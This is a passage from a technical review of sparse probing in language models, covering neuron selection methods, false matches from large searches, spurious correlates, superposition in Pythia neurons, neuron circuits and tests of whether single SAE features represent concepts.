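A layer with three neurons is enough to make these methods disagree. Let z be tense again, and let n and m be two independent nuisances, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

h₁ = z + n
h₂ = n
h₃ = z + m

The best pair is h₁ and h₂, because h₁ − h₂ = z. But h₂ alone carries no information about tense, so its mean difference is zero. Selection by mean difference picks h₁ and h₃, which allow at most 87.5% accuracy. Greedy search finds the perfect pair if it starts with h₁. If it starts with h₃, which is just as good on its own, it adds h₁ next and also stops at 87.5%. L1 regression with a light penalty finds h₁ and h₂, and so does an optimal search, unless a mean-difference filter has already removed h₂. A selected unit also need not represent the concept, because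 h₂ gets as much weight as h₁ even though it is unrelated to tense.

The differences are smaller on real networks. Gurnee and colleagues compared selection methods on more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive examples that the probe finds. The scores below are averages on held-out text, using the best layer for each concept and model.

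| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-regularised regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference almost matches methods that take 25 to 180 times as long. Regression beats the optimal search at k = 8, presumably because the search's guarantee of optimality has gaps. Eight random neurons score about 0.755, so a score of 0.75 at k = 8 is no evidence that a concept is concentrated in the chosen neurons.

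Mueller and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in December 2025, using Pythia-70M and their grammar-generated sentences. They measured the correlation between a probe's output and the concept's label, averaged over concepts. Regression did better at small k, and mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. Because they were mainly interested in low-dimensional recovery, they used regression to test whether one dimension is enough.

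On average, Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite order, with mean difference ahead for one or two neurons and regression ahead from three onwards. The two studies used different text and different measures, and neither isolates the cause. A saturation point found with one selection method may therefore partly reflect that method, and running a second method is an easy way to check.

### Whether a small probe can learn the task by itself

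Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have so little capacity that they are unlikely to learn the task themselves. This is convincing when applied to the probe's weights, because a yes/no probe on ten units has eleven adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise separate labels for thousands of words.

One way to check such claims is to use Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word a random label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points, or 33.0 with its weight matrix limited to rank 10. For the probe with a hidden layer, shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

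Even the rank-10 linear probe predicted most of the random labels correctly. But a limit on rank is much weaker than a limit on units, because a probe confined to ten directions can put weight on every neuron.

Selectivity also depends on the layer. The same linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorise a label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this kind of measure seems to fail. Its method uses a trained prompt to make the language model itself produce the label. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption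 that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

A more basic objection is that small probes are the wrong goal. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define probing as estimating mutual information, or how much the activation vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Every probe underestimates this quantity, and a better probe comes closer, so researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. On this view, learning the task is no different from finding the information in the representation.

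The same paper also shows that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence itself, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors. The amount of information therefore can't show what the network has gained by rearranging its input, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a better definition of how easy information is to extract. The number of units a probe needs is one possible measure of this ease. This seems a stronger reason for keeping k small than the claim that small probes cannot learn.

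That claim also leaves out the search for the units. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels, including a description of the probe, and argues that this avoids the tuning that selectivity requires. Measured the same way, a choice of ten neurons out of 768 takes about 74 bits to describe, while a hundred evenly split yes/no labels take only 100 bits to write out. With so few examples, the freedom to choose the neurons could explain much of a probe's apparent success, even though the probe is tiny.

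### How searching many units produces false matches

Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons across its six layers. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with a certain yes/no label. In a sample of N examples, the correlation between an irrelevant neuron and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Among 12,288 independent values, the one furthest from zero is typically about four standard deviations away. The best neuron will therefore correlate with the label at about

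4/√100 = 0.4 with 100 examples
4/√1,000 ≈ 0.13 with 1,000 examples

A neuron chosen in advance would typically reach only 0.08 and 0.025. Searching one layer of 2,048 neurons instead of all six layers hardly helps, since the best correlation with 100 examples is still about 0.36. Real neurons are not independent, so the effective number of tries is smaller and the problem is somewhat milder.

The error grows when the search can combine neurons. With 100 examples, the sum of the ten best irrelevant neurons, with their signs matched to the label, has a correlation of roughly 0.77 with the label. On the training data, these ten neurons would appear to represent the concept well.

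Testing on held-out data exposes the error, because the chosen neurons' correlation with new labels falls to about zero. But the researcher must set the test examples aside before choosing the neurons. If the researcher uses all the data to choose them and excludes the test examples only from the final training, the test score is inflated too. Reporting whichever layer has the best held-out score, as Gurnee and colleagues do, also inflates the score, but less, since they choose among at most 32 layers. Held-out data also can't correct a bad choice. With 100 examples, a researcher may well pass over a neuron whose true correlation with tense is 0.32 for an irrelevant one that happens to correlate at 0.4 in the sample. The test will then show only that the chosen neuron doesn't predict tense.

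A random-label baseline shuffles the labels and reruns the whole procedure, including the search. Doing this many times shows how good the best result tends to be by chance.

A random-basis baseline keeps the real labels and tests whether the neuron axes matter. For phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of early layers in Pythia-1B by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons. They searched the new coordinates the same way they had searched the neurons, and averaged the results over five random matrices. The best individual neurons predicted the phrases better than the best random mixtures. Because both searches had the same number of candidates, the size of the search cannot explain the gap.

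How many examples are enough? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on the error for a search in the other direction, which starts from one neuron and looks for the concept that matches it best. If the search covers M candidates and N examples and the score is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured score is within

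r = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2N )

of its true value, and the chosen candidate is within 2r of the best one. The proof adds up the chances of a misleading score for each candidate, so it works equally well for one concept and M neurons with fixed thresholds. For 12,288 neurons and δ = 0.05, r is 0.26 with 100 examples, 0.08 with 1,000 and 0.026 with 10,000. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so collecting more data helps far more than shortening the list. A probe that also fits weights to several neurons would need a looser limit.

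Scoring neurons on rare concepts takes much more data. One common score, AUROC, is the probability that a neuron is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one. If a concept appears in one example in 1,000, the formula for AUROC requires about 1,000 times as many examples as the formula for accuracy. Accuracy is a poor substitute, since a neuron that never responds is 99.9% accurate on such a concept.

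Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a match is. They create 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, repeat the search on each, and keep the most frequent answers until they cover 95 of the runs. A researcher could do the same with k-sparse probes and count how often each neuron is selected. This would reveal choices that depend on a few examples. It is less reliable for detecting a coincidence present throughout the dataset, because most of the resampled datasets will share it.

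### When a good classifier hides a bad ranking

Even with plenty of held-out data, a k-sparse probe's score depends on both the quality of the chosen neurons and the quality of the classifier that reads them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy Gaussian method and by mean difference. They then tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, along with reversed rankings, which put the supposedly worst neurons first, and a random ranking. The experiments covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and number, and three layers, for a total of 156 configurations, because not every language has every attribute.

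In almost half of the configurations, every proper ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one, as hoped, with either classifier. In the rest, one classifier given a random or reversed ranking could beat the other classifier given its own best ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier won this way once it had enough neurons. In other configurations, few informative neurons had bell-shaped activations, so the Gaussian classifier failed and the linear classifier won even with neurons from a bad ranking. Anyone who tested each ranking method only with its own classifier would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which neurons were informative.

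Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear classifier in every configuration. This suggests that it was memorising words, which helps to explain its wins. Even so, the linear classifier did better with a few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with a few from its own. With larger sets, its own ranking worked better.

The rankings were still informative. With the classifier held fixed, they usually beat a random ranking, and the three methods' lists of the top 100 neurons always overlapped more than expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov found that the mean-difference ranking usually came second or third by these scores, but did best in most of their separate tests of whether BERT uses the neurons.

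Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to this problem. For small k, if the solver proves that no other set of k neurons among the 50 it considers gives a linear classifier a lower loss, then a poor result can't be due to the ranking of those neurons. But a different classifier might still succeed on the same neurons. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a search for the sparsest probe may also leave out important neurons that duplicate the chosen ones, and finding those means removing the first set and searching again.

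### When the probe reads something else

A probe can pass all these tests and still read the wrong property. If most past-tense sentences in a dataset come from fantasy stories, a neuron that responds to fantasy will predict tense on held-out sentences from the same dataset. Random-label controls do not catch this. The random labels are unrelated to fantasy, so the probe scores low on the control and high on the real task, which makes it look selective. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but that conclusion also requires ruling out correlated properties such as fantasy.

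Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well accuracy reveals a probe's reliance on spurious correlations by building linear probes to exploit them. These probes were nearly as accurate as standard ones. They argue that ordinary probes are more likely to pick up such correlations than to represent only the intended concept. They propose measuring alignment with the concept directly, for instance by checking whether a probe's answers persist when the input is changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the risk is considerable because activation vectors have so many dimensions. A small k does not remove that risk, since the search still covers all of those dimensions.

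The choice of negative examples largely determines which correlates of a concept a probe can exploit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a researcher looking for a neuron that represents politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will do just as well. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will do nearly as well. The dataset therefore needs both people who aren't politicians and political text that doesn't mention politicians.

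For some tasks, the word itself is the obvious correlate. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with a baseline that represents each word without its context, and found that BERT provided more information about part of speech in only five of 11 languages.

Researchers who suspect a particular correlate can build a control for it, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position and removes any other. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average AUROC difference was 0.263 for the probes on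 Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, for those on LLaMA 3.1 8B. For tense, researchers could likewise shuffle the labels separately within fantasy, news and science sentences. A probe that was detecting fantasy instead of tense would then score no better than its control.

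## Observational studies: how many neurons a concept needs in trained language models

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found the two BERT neurons that largely separate English past from present tense as part of a much wider survey. They searched multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes such as tense, number, gender and case in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough to recover a reasonable share of the information, and further neurons added little.

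### Grammar in BERT and its contemporaries

The survey measured information as the fraction of uncertainty about an attribute that the probe removes. A score of 0 means the chosen neurons don't help predict the attribute, and 1 means they determine it completely. Accuracy alone could have been misleading. In Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value did about as well, and the information score was close to zero.

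Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the same search on fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. FastText needed only about 10 dimensions. With two dimensions, its average score was 0.306, around twice BERT's, but by 50 dimensions the gap between them had shrunk to 0.053.

The figure of 35 is approximate, partly because no fixed cut-off defines "a reasonable share", and partly because it depends on the Gaussian probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) replaces that probe with a linear one. The linear probe is trained on constantly changing subsets of neurons, with the others set to zero, while the method learns which subsets to favour. The trained probe then works on any subset without retraining.

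Across 29 combinations of language and attribute, the Gaussian probe's information score averaged −0.15 with 10 randomly chosen neurons, −1.20 with 50 and −3.97 with 100. True information can't be negative, and adding a neuron can't reduce it. The scores fell because some neurons' activations don't follow a bell curve, which made the probe assign high probability to wrong answers, although its accuracy was often higher than the linear probe's on the same neurons. When neurons were selected separately for each probe, the two did about equally well with a few neurons, but the linear probe did far better as the number grew.

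In the earlier curve, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted the best score that any subset had reached so far, so the line goes flat if the probe gets worse with more neurons, just as it does with real saturation. BERT may therefore hold usable information beyond the 35th neuron that the Gaussian probe could not read.

The same experiments show how much information lies outside the best few neurons. For six attributes, Stańczak and colleagues trained a new probe on each random set of neurons. The average score was 0.10 with 10 random neurons, 0.36 with 50, 0.52 with 100, 0.70 with 250 and 0.81 with all 768. A random third of the layer thus carries most of the information that the whole layer does. A concept that can be read from a few well-chosen neurons may therefore also be encoded in many others.

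The number of neurons a concept needs also varies by language. Grammatical gender needed more neurons in Russian and Polish, which have three genders in these data, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. However, the 30 most informative neurons for grammatical number overlapped significantly among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic, whereas two random sets of 30 would share about one neuron.

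Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) report much larger counts in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They pooled the neurons from every layer, 9,984 in BERT, and looked for the smallest set that let a probe come within half a percentage point of its accuracy with all the neurons. Labelling parts of speech took about 400 neurons in BERT. Labelling each word with its detailed syntactic role took 1,500 in BERT and 2,365, a third of the network, in a transformer version of ELMo.

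These counts are higher partly because each task covers a whole set of labels. Within part-of-speech tagging, interjections needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. The accuracy loss that researchers accept matters at least as much. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of two points instead of half a point, the 2,365 neurons fell to 716, and BERT's 1,500 fell to 698. A saturation point is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the accepted loss.

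### Phrases that share neurons

All three studies counted coordinates of layer outputs. Gurnee and colleagues instead probed neurons directly after the nonlinearity, where concepts are more likely to align with the coordinate axes. Their concepts ranged from parts of speech and programming languages to the occupations of famous people. In each of the seven Pythia models, they recorded how well the probe performed as the number of neurons it could use, k, fell from 256 to 1, and then examined individual neurons in detail.

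One case study examined 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, the dataset had 2,000 passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with the second word preceded by something else. A neuron that responded to "social" or "security" alone would therefore do badly at detecting the phrase.

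Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most contained German words starting with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 passages would have concluded that the neuron detects German.

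Adding the activations of several neurons solved much of the problem. In Pythia-1B, three neurons in the same early layer all responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other things. Because those other things mostly differed between neurons, the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else in the text. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

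Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at any given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never have to be represented at the same time. A simplified model of this sharing predicts neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input closely matches one of its triggers. The Pythia models had this pattern mainly in the first quarter of their layers. This is only indirect evidence of superposition, since something else could produce the same weights.

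A classifier can reach high accuracy while its positive and negative examples lie close together, but later layers may need a wider margin. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tracked the probe's loss, which keeps improving as the margin grows. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the loss of probes for phrases fell steadily as the number of neurons in the probe (k) rose, then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest that the k at which it stopped may be the number of neurons the model itself uses. If so, the k at which accuracy levels off would underestimate that number.

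### Neurons for languages and code

Gurnee and colleagues expected a different result for properties of a whole passage, such as being written in French or in the programming language Go. These properties matter to almost every prediction in the passage, and a passage can have several at once, so sharing neurons between them would hurt the model's predictions.

They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to identify the language. A neuron for French nouns would also have a high average on French text, so they recorded the activation on every token as well. They found neurons that were active on nearly all tokens in one context and few outside it. One neuron in Pythia-1B responded to "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

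They then fixed individual neurons at zero, a procedure known as ablation, and measured the effect on next-word prediction. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Two models aren't enough to establish a rule, but the larger one clearly depends much less on any single French neuron, even though these neurons detect French well.

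Even these neurons may not represent exactly one concept. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons did not activate inside comments. Ruling out a rare second meaning would require searching billions of tokens without knowing what that meaning might be.

### Larger models do not always need fewer neurons

On average, the larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the effect of size varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as the models grew. Size made little difference for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

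Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations that pull in opposite directions:

- Larger models learn rarer concepts. Even a small model has learned parts of speech, so extra size changes little there, while a neuron for a particular kind of fact may appear only in a large model.
- Larger models divide concepts more finely. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model.

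The comparison also favours large models, regardless of how they represent concepts, because the search covers far more candidates in them. Each layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 16,384 neurons, against 2,048 in the smallest model, and there are 32 layers instead of six. The random baseline in the scaling experiments does not correct for this, because it uses k random directions without searching for good ones. Some of the apparent gain with scale could come from searching more candidates.

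### Concepts that a few neurons did not recover

The clearest failure came when Gurnee and colleagues tried to find a neuron for falsehood, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes using few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that the probe combined many faint signs that a completion was unexpected rather than detecting a representation of truth. In their main experiments, the probes were limited to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. If the same limit applied here, accuracy may have stopped rising because no more neurons were available.

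Small probes also did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, although a full probe recovered them fairly well. Prefixes and suffixes depend on a single token, so the model's vector for that token already contains the information, and no later neuron has to compute it. A high saturation point can therefore mean that a concept is too simple to need a neuron.

In a third failure, small probes found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. Either an earlier layer had already computed the fact, or other neurons also represented it.

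### How to read a curve of accuracy against k

A probe may do badly with one neuron and well with three because the concept is in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues describe two other arrangements that produce the same pattern.

The concept may be a union of narrower ones. For example, a layer might have no neuron for athletes but one for each of five equally common sports. A probe using one of these neurons would find a fifth of the athletes with no false positives, giving an F1 score of 0.33. The score would rise to 0.75 with three neurons and 1 with all five.

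Or the concept may be a conjunction of broader ones. A layer could represent living female soccer players with three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. Suppose each property holds for half the people in the dataset, independently of the others. A probe for living female soccer players then has an F1 score of 0.40 if it requires one of the properties, 0.67 if it requires two, and 1 if it requires all three.

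Precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples the probe finds) help to tell these cases apart. In the union, the soccer neuron has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20% for athletes. In the conjunction, the neuron for women has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100% for living female soccer players. F1 hides this difference because it combines precision and recall into one number.

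| Arrangement | A single neuron's score | Neurons active on a positive example | What else activates a single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of narrower concepts | High precision, low recall | Usually one | Little |
| Conjunction of broader concepts | High recall, low precision | All of them | Related things, such as other women |
| Superposition | High recall, low precision | All of them | Unrelated things |

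Checking which neurons are active together therefore identifies a union, but it can't separate a conjunction from superposition. Three polysemantic neurons could respond to the same share of examples, in the same combinations, as the neurons for living people, women and soccer players. Probes on the two sets of neurons would then have identical scores at every k. The sets would differ only in whether the other inputs that activate each neuron have something in common, which the probe doesn't measure.

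A researcher has to judge whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a meaning. This is easy for a neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "Schönhe", but harder in other cases, because nobody has precisely defined shared meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged activations over every word in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything connected with a sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada.

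A neuron can also score highly for one concept while responding to other inputs that are rare in the sample. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Section headings caused the rest. Few of them appeared in the random sample of negative examples because most tokens in a paper are not part of a title or heading.

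Precision and recall also suggest how a single neuron's concept differs from the researcher's label. In the largest Pythia model, a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs because it responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Low precision can also be a sign of superposition, and all the neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision.

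Another possibility is that the layer has enough dimensions for all its concepts but represents them in directions at an angle to the neurons, as in the example with tense and a nuisance. For two-word phrases, one argument against this is that individual neurons beat the random-basis baseline. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a model must recognise more phrases, names and facts than it has neurons. That is plausible, but they infer it from what models can do rather than from a count of the features in a layer. The curve also covers one layer at a time, so it misses any concept that a model assembles across several layers.

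### From reading a concept to performing a task

Probing studies count the neurons that are enough to read a concept, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) counts the neurons that are enough for a model to carry out a task. The paper studies how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, for instance by continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has".

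They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. They measured the behaviour as m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every unit takes its average value. They also did the reverse, replacing only the units in the circuit, and called the corresponding fraction completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8, the model without the circuit scores 0.2 and m(nothing) is 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

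About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs.

One of the two choices that made the circuit this small was to treat the activations inside each nonlinear block, just after the nonlinearity, as the neurons. Earlier circuit studies had usually used the coordinates of what each block adds to the residual stream, and switching made circuits about 100 times smaller. This would be expected if the nonlinearity tends to align concepts with neurons. It also suggests that the early studies of BERT might have found fewer neurons per concept inside its nonlinear blocks, though none of these studies made that comparison.

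The other choice was how to estimate each neuron's effect on m. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the effect over small steps between the singular and the plural sentence. Neuron circuits found this way were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. A newer method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations during estimation. With RelP, neurons matched SAE features in both size and faithfulness. The final tests always used the original model, so approximation errors could lead to a poor choice of neurons but could not inflate the result. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, and larger SAE dictionaries did not make the SAE circuits noticeably smaller.

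The figure of 200 is not comparable with a probe's k because it covers all 32 layers and counts a neuron once for each position where it matters. It also includes neurons that help produce the verb, not only those that represent the subject's number. In the list of the most important neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries, only 14 act at the subject and four at the preposition after it. One of these responds to plural nouns in several languages. Most of the others act just before the verb, in late layers. The number of neurons that represent "plural" at any one point is therefore far smaller than 200.

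The test also misses neurons whose activation is the same for every sentence in the dataset. Replacing such a neuron's activation with the average changes nothing, so the circuit never needs to include it. The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, but they are not everything the model needs to write a verb. Arora and colleagues also tried a variant that set the removed neurons to zero and chose neurons without paired sentences. Neurons after the nonlinearity still gave the smallest circuits.

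Other tasks came closer to one neuron per concept. On 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on the answer's last digit. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 0.5 is chance. The best one, for sums ending in 1, reached 0.999. When they ran the same search for properties that base-10 arithmetic doesn't require, such as the remainder after division by 3, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance results of searching many neurons. However, the scores measure each neuron's estimated effect on the output, so a probe that read only its activation might do worse.

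The circuit for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the capital group changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. But the full circuit was still too large for a person to interpret easily, and choosing 23 neurons by hand could favor those that fit a particular explanation.

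### Newer models and overlapping sets of neurons

Arora and colleagues suggest that compact representations may be more common in newer designs, especially mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports this using the two-word phrases that Gurnee and colleagues introduced. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, individual neurons matched the phrases in 20.1% of cases, far more than in conventional models. The paper also found that transcoders captured the phrases easily. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate a nonlinear block using a large dictionary of sparsely active features. The paper warns that a sparse probe can score well on a unit that does not represent the concept. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports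 that Tigges and colleagues found evidence of sparse computation in the neurons of another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Even when a small set of neurons is enough to detect a concept, other sets may work too. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons predict when a model is hallucinating, and replicated the result in two models and on several datasets. But in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were correlated more strongly than 0.7 with others that the probe could have used instead. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only moderately similar sets, and the ranking from a sparse probe had little in common with the ranking from a full one. The paper therefore recommends that anyone who claims to have located a concept in a few neurons report these checks, test the neurons on other datasets, and compare any intervention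 on them with a baseline.

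## A controlled experiment: testing whether one dimension is enough

Steering a model through a single SAE feature assumes that one feature is enough to represent and control a yes/no concept. Mueller and colleagues tested control by steering the model. To test representation, they generated sentences with known concepts, trained k-sparse probes on them, and measured how much the probes improved as k rose from one.

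Most of the autoencoders needed about ten features before the improvement slowed. Ten is a tiny share of a dictionary with thousands of entries, but it is ten times as many as the assumption allows, and the concepts were simple.

### Sentences with known concepts

In ordinary text, a researcher who finds a unit that seems to track past tense can't easily rule out that the unit responds to something that usually accompanies past tense. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by using a grammar to generate more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

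Each sentence fills a template, such as subject, verb and object, with words from lists that match its labels. "The evil sorcerer" can be the subject of a negative fantasy sentence, and "the innovative company" suits positive news. The negative verbs include "criticizes", "condemns" and "rejects". A passive sentence in the past tense may use "was" or "had been". Treating each label value as a yes/no question, such as whether a sentence is about science, gives 11 binary concepts.

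The grammar also let Mueller and colleagues control how strongly two concepts were correlated. They picked a pair of values, such as science and positive sentiment, and selected training sentences so that the correlation between them was as close as possible to a target between 0 and 1. They trained the autoencoders and probes on these sentences and left the language model unchanged. The concepts remained uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that had merged science with positive sentiment would do badly on test sentences about failed experiments. In a second set of runs, they correlated past tense with passive voice.

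### The models and the autoencoders

The experiment used two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose residual streams have 512 and 2,304 coordinates. Mueller and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- A ReLU SAE penalises the total size of the activations, as in the simplest design.
- A Top-K SAE keeps the largest activations for each input, 128 of them here, and sets the rest to zero. (This K is a setting of the autoencoder and has nothing to do with the k of a k-sparse probe.)
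- A SpADE SAE measures the distance from the activation vector to a stored point for each feature and activates the features whose points are closest. This design can capture concepts that a flat boundary doesn't separate.
- A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences, and tries to describe that difference as a change in only a few concepts.

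They also tested public SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text. The sparsity of the codes varied greatly. The ranges below cover the different correlations in the training data.

| Autoencoder | Features active on Pythia-70M | Features active on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 41–46% | 50% |
| Top-K | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| SpADE | 33–41% | 3–4% |
| SSAE | about 1% | 8–9% |
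| Public SAE | 0.2% | 0.4% |

For comparison, Mueller and colleagues ran the same tests on a randomly initialised SAE and on the neurons of the residual stream (its raw coordinates). They also trained a full probe on the residual stream with the correct labels to show how well a linear method could do.

The full probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own concepts in both models, and no better than chance on unrelated ones. A linear probe reads a yes/no concept from a single direction, so each of the 11 concepts has one direction in the residual stream that is enough to detect it. The open question is whether any single SAE feature matches that direction.

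### How the scores work

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For each binary concept, Mueller and colleagues search all the features for the one whose activation correlates most strongly with the label on the training sentences. They then measure that feature's correlation on the test sentences:

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j ρ(f̂_j, z_j)

where z_j is the label for concept j, f̂_j is the activation of the best feature for it, ρ is their correlation and n is the number of concepts. They average over the values of a concept first, so the four domains together count as much as the two tenses. For a k-sparse probe, the probe's output replaces the activation of the single feature.

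Correlation is a stricter measure than accuracy. Suppose a probe's output follows a bell curve around +2 when the concept is present and around −2 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1, and that both cases are equally common. The probe is right 97.7% of the time, but its correlation with the label is only 0.89. If extra features halved the standard deviation, the correlation would rise to 0.97, while accuracy could rise by only about two points. Correlation may therefore keep rising with k after accuracy has levelled off, so a saturation point of ten measured by correlation could be lower if measured by accuracy.

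MCC shows how good the best single feature is, but it doesn't explain a low score. For that, Mueller and colleagues used four scores from an existing framework called DCI-ES. They train a probe to predict each concept from all the features and record how important each feature is for each concept. The scores are:

- Disentanglement is 1 if each feature matters for only one concept, and 0 if each feature matters equally for all of them.
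- Completeness is 1 if each concept depends on only one feature, and 0 if it depends equally on all of them.
- Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe.
- Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. It is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest loss.

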